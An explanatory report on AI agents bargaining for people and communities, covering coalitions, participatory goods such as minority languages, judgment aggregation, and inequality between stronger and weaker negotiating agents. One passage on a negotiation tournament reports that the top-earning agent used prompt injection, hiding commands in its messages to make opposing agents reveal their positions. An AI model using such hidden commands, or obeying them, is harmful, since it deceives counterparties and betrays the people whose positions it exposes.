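| What people fund | What each person gets |
|---|---|
| Everyone funds copies of themselves | 1 |
| Every pair funds its own nation | 1.6 |
| Everyone funds the universal good | 2.2 |
| One pair funds its nation, the rest fund the universal good | 3.58 for the pair, 1.98 for the others |

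A pair of compatriots that switches its funding from the universal good to its nation gains 1.6 and loses only 0.22, so switching is better for it whatever the other pairs do. If every pair switches, everyone gets 1.6 instead of 2.2. The pairs are also unstable, because if one compatriot keeps the promise to fund the nation, the other can get 1.8 by secretly funding copies of themselves.

One agent per nation would stop that cheating inside the pairs, but the temptation to cheat between nations would be just as strong. It would also make the nation the natural unit of bargaining, though people might gain more by organising around something broader. Personal agents could join a universal coalition and a national one in whatever proportions their owners liked, but they would have to resist the temptation to cheat both within nations and between them.

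The universal coalition need not collapse completely. Suppose pairs can leave it one at a time, and those who remain will disband once they would do better as separate nations, where each person gets 1.6. With eighteen or sixteen people left, each remaining member gets 1.98 or 1.76, so the coalition continues. With fourteen left, each would get only 1.54, so they would disband. A pair in the coalition of sixteen therefore stays because its exit would end the universal good, just as the 200 people who save the marsh stay because each of them is needed. The two nations that left ride free and get 3.36 per person, while the other eight keep the coalition going and get 1.76.

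Some side deals are better for their members than full cooperation. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values national benefit at a hundredth of a private project and the universal good at a ten-thousandth. Cooperating with a billion compatriots gives the nationalist a value of 10 million per unit spent, while cooperating with all ten billion people on the universal good gives only 1 million. In general, people prefer the smaller coalition if its size times the value they put on its goal is greater than the same product for the larger one. Better bargaining would not bring this nationalist into the universal coalition without a change in values or a side payment.

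### Does one coalition end up including everyone?

Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, studies bargaining as a process in which people repeatedly sign and end binding agreements. Individuals and existing blocs can join under a wider agreement if everyone it would cover consents, and they share the gains. Ending an agreement also ends every wider agreement built on it. Total payoffs are highest in what Heitzig calls the grand coalition, where one agreement covers everyone.

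Once the players reach the grand coalition, they stay in it. They are sure to reach it if there are only three players, or if each has less to gain from a better division than from full cooperation. They also reach it if they are impatient and every agreement profits its signatories. Otherwise they might form and dissolve smaller agreements forever, because some players may want to form a smaller bloc first and then enter the grand coalition on better terms. In one four-player example, two players get 120 each if they sign with each other first, but only 4 each if all four sign at once. Heitzig proves that players can't keep forming and dissolving agreements on a fixed schedule, but whether they could do so at random is an open question.

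Faster agents don't make this easier. If the parties can meet again in a few seconds, another round without a deal delays the gains very little, so they lose little by holding out for a better share. Heitzig thinks AI negotiators are likely to face the unresolved case, in which negotiation is fast, anyone can leave, and people divide the gains of each period as they arise. He advises their designers to have them divide the expected long-term gains instead, and to make agreements hard to leave without the others' consent, for instance by holding members' money in escrow.

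Heitzig's result depends heavily on the rule that an exit ends every wider agreement. If the rule applied to the twenty people, a pair that left the universal coalition would end the whole agreement and get 1.6 instead of 2.2, so it would stay. The model doesn't cover the case in which one member leaves and the others carry on, which is how free-riders usually gain. Ending the deal at the first exit also makes it brittle, like a contract that needs every signature. Heitzig's players aren't harmed by this brittleness because they have no private information and never make mistakes.

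They can also compensate one another without limit. If they couldn't, Heitzig notes, people might settle permanently into a coalition smaller than the grand coalition. No payment could compensate a strict Preserver for a settled valley, and such people are probably more common in value communities than in ordinary markets.

### How many people should share power?

Forethought's essay on moral diversity estimates that, setting aside fairness and legitimacy, between 10,000 and one million powerholders would be best for reaching a nearly ideal future. This is fewer than one might expect if the gains from shared goods grow with the number of people who cooperate, since that would seem to favor giving as many people as possible a say.

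The upper figure comes largely from moral public goods. People who give a shared good a thousandth of the weight of their private projects will fund it only if there are at least a thousand of them. Forethought guesses that this weight is equally likely to fall in each factor of ten between one millionth and one. Every tenfold increase in the number of powerholders then raises the chance of success by the same amount, until the number reaches a million. Forethought thinks weights below a millionth are unlikely, because people might not notice so faint a preference and would probably find a better deal with a smaller group.

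With more powerholders, it is also more likely that at least one wants to do as much good as possible and can buy up distant galaxies that hardly anyone else wants. Forethought thinks that anywhere from one person in four to one in a million might fit this description. The lower figure of 10,000 comes partly from the risk that one powerholder destroys everything, which Forethought guesses between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million would do. On that assumption, having more than 10,000 powerholders does more harm than good, though Forethought doubts that a single person would be able to destroy everything.

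Each of these ranges is a guess, and the estimate depends on them. In an earlier essay on moral public goods, Forethought found it somewhat plausible that people would value private projects a few billion times as much as shared ones, which would make billions of powerholders useful. The estimate also assumes that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people do, and that large numbers of them can make deals. If large numbers can't make deals, adding more powerholders doesn't help to fund shared goods. Forethought thinks the best number is probably higher than its estimated range.

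The estimate counts the people whose values affect the outcome, and that number can be very different from the number of agents. A hundred group agents that accurately added up the wishes of a million members could still fund a good that each member values only slightly. But if each agent pursued a single official creed, the future would reflect about a hundred sets of values, and many weak preferences shared across communities would be left out.

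### Coalitions with AI members

Coalitions also need a goal that enough people can accept, and software may help to find one. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) simulates agents that each start with their own ideal version of a text, such as a constitution. A mediator picks two coalitions and suggests a compromise closer to the larger one's position. The members vote on whether to move to it, and the process repeats until a majority supports one text. The agents converged on texts that a majority preferred to the status quo. But the mediator knew everyone's ideal text, and the agents voted only on how close a proposal came to their own. They also didn't have to contribute anything, so they had no reason to free-ride.

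Human partners may also treat a person's agent worse than they would treat the person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, although all the players were people.

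In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about 18 percent less than players labeled as human. Others left them out of the final deal slightly more often, in 16.5 percent of rounds compared with 11.8 percent for players labeled as human. Most of the earnings gap came from the terms they got when they were included, and it persisted when all three players signed. Players labeled as human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the opponent labeled as human and 2.4 to the one labeled as AI.

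Some groups read that the AI players acted on behalf of a human. This made little difference to the gap, though the data can't rule out a small effect. People who send an agent to join a coalition of humans might therefore start at a disadvantage, however well the agent bargains. The gap was almost twice as large when two of the three players had the human label as when two had the AI label. Groups with only AI labels earned nearly as much as groups with only human labels, so the disadvantage may matter most while some people use agents and others still bargain for themselves.

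## Are there goods that no single person's agent can bargain for?

One person can be glad that a planet is wild or a galaxy is happy even if nobody else cares, but the last speaker of a language has lost most of what made it worth having. Some philosophers conclude that goods like a language belong to the group that shares them, and that adding up what each member wants misses part of the value of these goods. If so, a community might need its own agent for reasons unrelated to bargaining power or free-riding.

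### Clean air, flood walls and conversation

Clean air is a public good because a town can't stop any resident from breathing it, but each resident benefits from it individually. Whether people can be kept from using a good sometimes depends on technology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of radio, which anyone could once tune in to but digital broadcasters can now restrict. A flood wall may take hundreds of people to build, but it would still protect the last resident if everyone else moved away.

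A *participatory good* exists only in being shared. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume coined the term, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* gives friendship, team games and convivial parties as examples. Réaume adds aspects of sharing a language and belonging to a religious community. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron's *Can communal goods be human rights?* calls similar goods "communal". Morauta's *Rights and Participatory Goods* (2005) defines participatory goods as those that consist of an activity needing more than one participant. When friends talk all evening, for example, the talking is part of the friendship rather than a way of producing it.

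A language combines different kinds of goods. People can read its poems alone, but compiling its dictionary takes many people, and conversing in it requires another speaker.

Free-riding is less of a threat in bargaining over participatory goods, because nobody can enjoy a conversation, for example, without taking part. The greater danger is what *Reconfiguring Essential and Discretionary Public Goods* calls the problem of assurance. People may be willing to do their part but hold back because they doubt that others will do theirs.

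### What might belong to a group

In "Irreducibly Social Goods", the philosopher Charles Taylor argues against the view that we can explain every good by what it does for separate individuals. Keba (2010) explains in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity* that Taylor accepts this view for national defence but not for language. A sentence makes sense only as part of a system of words and rules that the speaker didn't create, and the system survives only because people keep speaking. Taylor thinks the same is true of a culture and its members' actions.

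According to Rothfork's teaching notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, Taylor also argues that a musical culture is more than a means to the pleasure individual musicians get from it. A means could be replaced with another, but nobody can have the experience of playing that music without the culture. He concludes that if the experience is worth having, the culture is worth fostering for itself.

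Keba stresses that on Taylor's view shared goods are still good for people, though for "us" together and not just for you and me separately, and Taylor doesn't treat cultures as a kind of person. Taylor values culture because it makes human choice possible. Keba objects that culture itself depends on other things, such as the biological fact of death, which every culture has to interpret. If everything that makes choice possible deserves protection, culture has no special claim to it. This weakens Taylor's case for giving cultures political autonomy, but a conversation still takes more than one person.

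Joseph Raz offers a more modest account. A group has a collective right when its members' combined interest in a public good is strong enough to impose a duty on someone else, though no single member's interest would be. *Group Rights* applies this to a city with dangerous traffic. The wishes of all its pedestrians might oblige the city to build safe walkways, even though one pedestrian's wish doesn't. Ten thousand agents acting together would then have a strong claim, though an agent pressing one client's case would have none. They wouldn't need a group agent, and the pedestrians wouldn't need to have anything else in common.

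Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, extend the idea to nations and other "encompassing groups", whose cultures shape the tastes, careers and friendships of the people who grow up in them. They argue that a group's interests aren't the sum of its members' interests. An American moon landing, for example, may raise the world's admiration for the United States without benefiting any American. But they hold that a group's interests matter morally only because of their value to individuals, so their moral importance depends partly on the group's size.

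Margalit and Raz argue that the right to decide whether a territory becomes a state belongs to the group. They would require an overwhelming majority, because the decision is hard to reverse, and the new state would have to be likely to respect its inhabitants' basic rights. They reject giving each component part a veto, because that rule doesn't define the parts. They ask whether everyone whose surname begins with "g" and ends with "e" would count as one. A platform that invited value communities to send agents would likewise have to decide what counts as a community before any bargaining began.

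### A language sold one household at a time

Suppose 1,000 people, each in a separate household, speak a minority language at home. When they all use it, the language is worth $1 a year to the least attached speaker, $2 to the next, and so on up to $1,000 to the most attached. If only half of them use it, it is worth half as much to each. A government that wants to save money on bilingual schools offers every speaker $300 a year to stop using the language at home. The offer stays open, and each speaker's personal agent accepts once the language is worth less than $300 a year to that speaker.

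| Round | Speakers at the start | Total who have sold by the end | Speakers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| 2 | 700 | 428 | 572 |
| 3 | 572 | 524 | 476 |
| 4 | 476 | 630 | 370 |
| 5 | 370 | 810 | 190 |
| 6 | 190 | 1,000 | 0 |

Each speaker's sale makes sense given what the other speakers have done. Yet 700 of the 1,000 speakers would rather have the language in full use than the $300. Full use was worth $500,500 a year to all the speakers together, and the government has paid $300,000 to end it.

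Each sale makes the remaining speakers more willing to sell, so as long as the offer stays open, the language disappears whoever sells first. But a government that could tailor its offers could save money by starting with the least attached speaker and paying each one only what the language was worth to them at that moment. The whole language would then cost about $167,000. The speaker in the middle would get about $250, and the most attached speaker would get $1 because nobody would be left to talk to.

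Perhaps no individual has the right to sell the language. A speaker is surely free to use another language at home, but the first person to sell gives up something worth $1 to them and, by leaving, makes the language worth about $500 less to everyone else. The sale harms people who aren't part of it, much as the rancher's cattle harm the farmer in Coase's example.

Réaume would give the community a right to its language against outsiders, but not against its own members. She thinks making reluctant people keep a language going would burden them too much. On this view, the speakers together could demand that the government withdraw its offer or keep the schools open, but they couldn't stop the least attached speaker from switching.

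### Only persons have interests

Hartney (1991), in *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights*, defends "value-individualism", the view that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value. Hartney considers a linguistic minority whose children would do better by assimilating, though this could end their language. If someone says the group has an interest in the children not assimilating, Hartney asks whether this means more than that some members' interests conflict with the interests of the members as a whole.

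Waldron is more open to group interests, arguing in *Taking Group Rights Carefully* that logic alone can't rule out a community having interests of its own. But the loss from the sale of the language can be explained without them. It consists entirely of what each speaker would have gained from the others continuing to speak it.

In *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*, Goemans says Réaume thinks one person's interest in a participatory good is too weak to justify a right to the good's core. Morauta replies that individuals can have *conditional rights* to such goods. A person may speak their native language with anyone who chooses to speak it back, and others mustn't interfere, but nobody has a duty to join in. Morauta compares this with the right to marry, which doesn't entitle anyone to a spouse.

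Personal agents could turn this into a conditional offer: "I'll keep using the language if 70 percent of us do." Whether such an offer works depends on how much the government pays. At $200 a year, 725 speakers would keep the language even without the offer if they trusted one another. But if each expected more than 800 of the others to sell, even the most attached speaker would take the money. The conditional offer prevents this because the language is still worth more than $200 to 715 speakers when 70 percent remain, so enough people sign.

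At $300 the same offer fails. When only 700 people use the language, anyone who originally valued it at less than $429 prefers the money, so only 572 sign, fewer than the 700 needed. No other percentage works either, because a higher one needs signatures from people who value the language less, and a lower one means fewer speakers, which makes the language worth less to those who sign.

The keener speakers can still save the language by paying others to stay. To keep 700 speakers, they would have to pay about $5,700 a year in total, or 5 cents of each dollar they gain. The problem was therefore mostly the lack of a contract, though the contract needs payments as well as conditions. Payments bring back the problem of the nature reserve, where keen residents pretended to care less than they did. Speakers have less room to bluff, because anyone whose bluff leaves them out of the agreement loses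 the conversation too. The contract also leaves out the children who would have grown up speaking the language, since they have no agents yet.

### When payment spoils the good

Some participatory goods are possible even when the participants' motives are mixed. Morauta describes a tired jazz trumpeter who plays one evening solely because of obligations to the trio and its record label. The three still improvise together, and the music is as good as ever. But Morauta allows that friendship may require participation that is voluntary in a sense that the trumpeter's wasn't.

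A language spoken at home may be more like jazz, since a child can learn it from a parent who has mixed reasons for speaking it. Worshipping together seems closer to friendship. A congregation could fill its pews by paying a third of its members to attend, but it might lose what the others came for. Its members can still make conditional offers without money, such as "I'll come if you do", but they can't use the payments that saved the language at $300. A rich outsider may therefore find communities like this the easiest to break up, because their members can't pay one another to stay.

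Putting a price on something can be a problem even if nobody pays. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a single numerical scale suits only narrow settings where people are willing to measure their values against one another. Krier's bargaining clubs ask each owner for the lowest sum they would accept, but a believer who won't name a sum for a shrine may not have one. If the believer's agent fills in an enormous figure, it misrepresents its owner. If it refuses to give a figure, other parties may think it is holding out for more.

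### Values that people work out together

An agent can also ask its owner what they want before they have formed a view. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values, often differently in different contexts, rather than consulting a fixed list. Taylor's account of culture leads to a similar conclusion. According to Rothfork's notes, people can't know what a practice such as music or science will give them until they have spent years in it, and by then it has changed them. Members of a church who have never discussed distant planets may, once they do, reach a view together that none of them held before.

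This is a good reason for a community to deliberate before anyone bargains, and the kami that Tang and Green propose could help. But once the members have made up their minds, each could still send a personal agent.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against confusing what people want, all things considered, with what they think a shared norm should be. The hundredth speaker in the language example would gladly take the $300, but might also think that governments shouldn't pay anyone to abandon a language. An agent that asks only for a price will miss that judgement.

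They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) call for aligning institutions as well as AI systems, using "thick models of value". In philosophy, a thick concept both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "sacred" do, and a price leaves out most of what such a concept means. If agents followed agreed norms of this kind, speakers might never receive the government's offer. People would have to agree on the norms before the trading started, but they could do so as individuals.

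### Three judges and one verdict

Another argument for group agents is about consistency. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable only if the contract forbade the act and the defendant did it.

| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did the defendant do it? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
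| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for liability and a majority rejects liability. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that it could arise in any group that reasons together and called it the *discursive dilemma*.

List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that when questions are linked like those in the table, a broad class of voting rules will sometimes leave the group with an inconsistent or incomplete set of answers. This holds for every rule that accepts any consistent views the members may have, counts every member equally, and settles each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, describes this as the first of many impossibility theorems.

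The court can avoid the contradiction by voting on the two reasons and deducing the verdict, but it then finds the defendant liable against the opinion of two judges. Or it can vote only on the verdict and give up a shared explanation. List and Pettit argue that organised groups can be agents, with beliefs and aims that depend on their members' own but don't just copy them. A group that keeps its views consistent will sometimes have to hold a view that most of its members reject.

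A group agent would soon run into this problem. Suppose most members of a congregation think a valley is sacred, and most think a road would damage it. If only a third hold both beliefs, most members may still be willing to let the road through. An agent that polled members on each question separately would tell the Settlers that the road would damage a sacred place and that the congregation doesn't object. To negotiate sensibly, the agent needs a procedure for reconciling these answers, and in cases like this, whoever chooses the procedure also decides the congregation's position.

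The dilemma doesn't give the congregation interests that outweigh its members'. List and Pettit themselves think that something is good only if it is good for individual people or other sentient beings, and they would give groups fewer rights than persons. The dilemma also doesn't make a group agent necessary for every deal, since the members' personal agents could agree on a route for the road without agreeing on why it is acceptable.

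Green (1991), in *Two Views of Collective Rights*, separates the rights of collective agents from rights to collective goods, and one often exists without the other. The 1,000 speakers share a language but have no way to decide anything as a group. A trading company can make decisions and keep promises without any participatory good at stake. So a community that shares such a good doesn't automatically need a single negotiator.

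The case for a single community agent is stronger when the community must interpret a deal for a long time. If the congregation agrees to protect sacred valleys on other planets, people will eventually ask whether a new kind of settlement breaks the agreement. Polling on each new case separately could produce contradictory rulings, and the Settlers would not know what they had agreed to.

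## What happens when some people's agents bargain better than others'?

Nash assumed that his bargainers were equally skilled, and the calculations about blocs and coalitions make the same assumption. Real agents will differ in skill because their owners will have different models, instructions and amounts of money. Preservers who could win 60 percent of the land from equally skilled opponents may win much less if the Settlers' agents bargain better than theirs.

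*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) sorts these differences into three kinds. *Availability* is whether someone can use an agent, which depends on price, language and law. *Quality* covers intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools such as databases, and disposition, since an aggressive agent may do well in negotiation but badly in customer service. *Quantity* is how many agents someone can run. A rich party could have a hundred agents research the other side at once, although the gains shrink quickly if the agents are very similar.

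### A market run by agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran among 69 employees of its San Francisco office in December 2025. An AI model interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee then got $100 to spend and an agent with instructions based on the interview. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's messaging system without consulting their owners.

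Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. The employees didn't know about the difference. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and people exchanged goods such as a snowboard in 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

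People whose agents ran on Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals than people whose agents ran on Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken bicycle to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

When an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus. But these averages cover different items. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item, a buyer using Haiku, the weaker model, paid only $2.45 more, so part of the $5.55 difference probably comes from the mix of goods.

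People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance.

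The experiment was a small pilot with volunteers who worked together at an AI company. The stakes were low, and nobody had much reason to exploit anyone. The sample is too small to rule out that people sometimes notice a bad agent. Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, so part of the price advantage may come from Opus finding better opportunities.

Even so, the ratings are a problem for Krier's expectation that users will quickly identify bad agents and switch to better ones. The employees saw the results of all four markets side by side, which ordinary customers won't, and still couldn't reliably tell which agent had served them better. A Preserver would find this even harder, because a wild planet has no market price. Independent testers could help by putting every agent through the same simulated negotiations and publishing the scores. Sharp and colleagues suggest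 tracking the gap between free and premium agents this way.

### Model, instructions and patience

Other experiments also find that a stronger model usually helps, though they disagree about how much. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real cars, electronics and homes. The baseline was negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. When a weaker model replaced the seller, the price fell by 9.5 percent on average. When a weaker model replaced the buyer, the price rose by about 2 percent. The 9.5 percent is a drop in the sale price, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost earnings. The seller's costs stayed the same, so profits must have fallen by a larger percentage.

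Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found a similar imbalance in 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, the buyer got 37.9 percent of the surplus. Replacing the buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share to 35.2 percent, but replacing the seller instead raised it to 52.3 percent. GPT-5.2 did better as a seller partly because it held out longer. If this pattern extends beyond commerce, a weak agent would do the most harm to people whose consent others want to buy, such as a small community with rights over a river. In Project Deal, however, weak buyers and weak sellers lost about the same amount.

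A more capable model isn't always the better bargainer. When Liang and Xu matched leading models from different companies, Google's Gemini kept 48 percent of the surplus as a seller, but Alibaba's Qwen kept only 27 percent. Among newer models, *TERMS-Bench* (2026) found that Doubao 2.0 Pro closed deals in about two rounds for a low surplus, while Claude Opus 4.6 took more than four rounds and won more. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four models with human negotiators, found that better models did not bargain better.

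The instructions people give their agents also affect how well they bargain. In the tournament described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), people competed by writing instructions for agents that all ran on the same model. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, warm agents reached more deals. Dominant agents won more for themselves when they reached a deal, but created less value overall. The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in its messages that made other agents reveal their positions. Its creator worked for a company that specialises in AI negotiation. The best all-round agent reasoned through its goals and the other side's likely priorities before making any offer, and took precautions to keep that reasoning private.

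In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents that haggled over a used car. Everyone had the same goal, yet the results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Personal traits such as gender and personality explained about 17 percent of the variation, even though the agents knew nothing about their owners. Better models made little difference in the experiment. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

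Project Deal found the opposite. Sellers who asked their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from setting higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for the same didn't pay less. The results probably differ because people in the other two experiments wrote the whole strategy themselves, while in Project Deal a model interviewed them and supplied most of the skill. If so, agents that interview their owners could greatly reduce the advantage of people who are good at writing instructions.

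In Liang and Xu's experiments, how patient each agent was told to be had the biggest influence on how the parties split the surplus. In matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67 percent of the surplus when they were the patient side and about 26 percent when the seller was. The experiment's design explained only about 15 percent of the total variation, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that.

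An owner who needs a deal urgently could therefore instruct an agent to bargain as if there were no hurry, which is hard for a worried person to do face to face. But both sides in these experiments knew how patient the other was. A real opponent who knows the owner is desperate might not believe the agent, and any delay would still hurt the owner.

### What money does when agents are equal

Krier accepts that wealth would still affect the outcome even if everyone had the same model and equally good instructions. A poor farmer who needs cash now, for example, may sell a factory the right to pollute for a low price.

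Nash's rule gives an idea of how large this effect could be. Suppose the farmer and the factory can split a $1,000 gain from a deal. Each extra dollar is worth the same to the factory, but the farmer's satisfaction depends on the logarithm of their wealth, so each doubling of their money feels equally good. A farmer with $10,000 in savings gets about $494 of the gain, one with $1,000 gets about $455, and one with $100 gets only about $342. Although the agents are equally good at bargaining in each case, the poorer farmer gets less because even a small payment makes a big difference to them.

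A larger budget can also lead an agent to bargain less. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price within budget, and some told the seller their limit and then paid more than the list price. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points larger with the smallest budgets than with the largest. An owner can fix this by giving the agent a lower limit. Weak agents created a more serious problem for poorer users by sometimes overspending. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, accepted deals above its budget about 12 percent of the time, and overspending was most common when budgets were low.

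Krier's proposal to give each person an equal vote on community values would remove much of wealth's effect on those decisions. It wouldn't help with bargains between communities that have no common government to hold the vote.

### Cheaper agents and public agents

Krier replies that good agents will soon be cheap, and compares them to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Recent price trends support this prediction. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of a given level of performance may be falling 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Even at 10-fold, a negotiation that costs $100 to run today would cost $10 in a year and $1 in two. The paper also cites a lower estimate for some tasks, with costs falling only about 3-fold a year on one mathematics test. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights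 and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models.

But these prices are for a fixed level of ability, and a rich opponent can always buy the newest model. Being a year behind would matter little in a market where people trade every week, because the losses would be small and people could upgrade. It could matter a great deal if communities divide distant galaxies only once. If a community with last year's agent got one percentage point less of ten billion galaxies, it would permanently lose 100 million of them. Poorer communities would therefore have a reason to insist on delaying such a deal or reopening it once everyone has comparable agents.

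Krier also wants governments or charities to pay for basic agents, much as they pay for public defenders. One version is an "agent voucher", modelled on Sweden's school vouchers, which people could spend with competing providers. Krier would make the vouchers generous for voting, healthcare and legal rights, but not for disputes over parking. Another version gives everybody a basic amount of computing power to use as they like, so that no official has to decide which negotiations are essential. Krier thinks combining the two would be best and that the cost would be modest.

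Neither version would make agents equal. A voucher pays for an adequate agent, and people with money can add to it to buy a better one. Sharp and colleagues also warn that a single government provider could lock people in and weaken competition, and that a cap on how powerful agents can be might hold back useful innovation.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses another proposal, certifying agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability, but suggests that an easy solution is unlikely. Matching agents this way could work in an ordinary market, where a buyer can choose another seller, but it would fail in an agreement that needs everyone's consent, because nobody can replace a party whose agent is too strong.

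Everyone could also use the same model. This would remove one source of inequality, but the tournament by Vaccaro and colleagues shows that much inequality would remain. Everyone would also depend on one provider, and a trick that fooled one agent would probably fool them all.

It may be better to choose rules that leave less room for bargaining skill. In an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, nobody can do better than bid what the item is worth to them, so a skilled agent has no advantage over a simple one that bids its owner's true value. A hub that divides land by a published formula would leave agents nothing to haggle over, though they could still misreport what their owners want. However, Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no such rules can guarantee every worthwhile sale between two parties without outside money.

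### Does only the gap matter?

If bargaining only divided a fixed sum, giving everyone better agents would achieve nothing. Suppose two people split $1,000 equally. For $20, either can buy a stronger agent that gets 57 percent of the money against an ordinary one. If only one buys it, the buyer ends up with $550 and the other with $430. If both buy it, they split the money equally again and have $480 each. Buying is the better choice whatever the other person does, so both buy and end up worse off than if neither had. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, also treat the design of agents as a game whose stable outcome can be bad for everyone, and propose a mediator to change the incentives. The incentive to buy a stronger agent grows with the size of the deal. With only $100 at stake, the agent would gain its buyer $7 and cost $20,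 so nobody would buy it.

Better agents can also find better deals and avoid bad ones. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the strongest never did. When agents negotiated with copies of themselves, the strongest group captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains, compared with 91 percent for the weakest. But pairing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini produced about as much total value as pairing equal models, and the mismatch mainly affected how that value was divided.

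An agent's absolute quality therefore matters most until it can reliably recognise a good deal, and after that the gap between agents matters more. Vouchers are a good remedy for low quality but a weak one for the gap. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", which treats access to an agent as something justice requires for everyone, like basic rights. It would guarantee each person an agent good enough to be useful, even if others had better ones. That standard seems reasonable for claiming benefits or comparing insurance, but it is harder to accept where one party's gain is another's loss.

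Agents may also keep finding better deals up to a much higher level of ability in moral trades than in supply contracts. A contract over price and quantity has a best answer that a good model can calculate. Deals between moral outlooks may include hybrid goods nobody has thought of yet, so a community might gain from facing a more inventive opponent even if it wins a smaller share.

### Sharing one strong negotiator

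A community can split the cost of a negotiator that no member could afford alone. If it costs $1 million to research the other side, design a strategy and test it, a community of 100,000 pays $10 per member. The community also needs only a few people who are good at instructing agents, so members who are bad at it get the same terms from outsiders as everyone else, much as a union contract can cover both good and bad hagglers.

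Members could get most of this benefit without bargaining as one party if they paid for the strategy together and gave a copy to each member's personal agent. This would also avoid the joint-bargaining paradox. If running each copy costs $1, each member would pay $11 instead of $10. The group agent has a much larger advantage if the negotiation needs a lot of computing power. If bargaining well takes $10,000 of computing, each member would pay $10,010 with a personal agent and $10.10 with the group agent.

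Free-riding is another reason to pay through the group. A rich Preserver's excellent agent wins wild land for poor Preservers too, so each member may leave the expense to others. For the same reason, gaps in the quality of members' agents do less harm when members want the same thing than when they disagree. If the two moderates have better agents than the four strict Preservers, they may get their villages on terms that the strict members could have resisted with equal agents. A group agent would take that contest out of the talks with the Settlers, but it could reappear when members decide on the agent's instructions, because those with strong personal agents could draft the most persuasive proposals and lobby the others. Giving each member one vote limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

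Pooling also leaves existing gaps between communities and can create new ones. If each member pays $10, a community of 100,000 has $1 million to spend on its negotiator and a community of 1,000 has $10,000, even if their members are equally rich. Each member of the smaller community would have to pay $1,000 to match the larger one.

Letting communities pool their members' vouchers would help poor communities more than small ones, since the larger community would still have a hundred times as much to spend. A fixed grant to every community would help the small ones, but it would reward movements for splitting into sects, as platforms do when they count every party equally. Small communities could instead share the cost of a strategy. A temple and a bird-watching society could pay for the same negotiating software without agreeing on what is sacred, as long as each keeps its own agent and instructions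 and they aren't bargaining against each other.

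## What does wage bargaining show about the spread of outcomes?

When a union signs a contract, people who are good at haggling and people who hate it usually end up on the same pay scale, much as members of a community would share the same terms if one agent bargained for them all. Workers who negotiate their own pay are more like people with personal agents. Economists have compared the two kinds of bargaining for decades, so wages provide the best evidence on how each one divides the gains.

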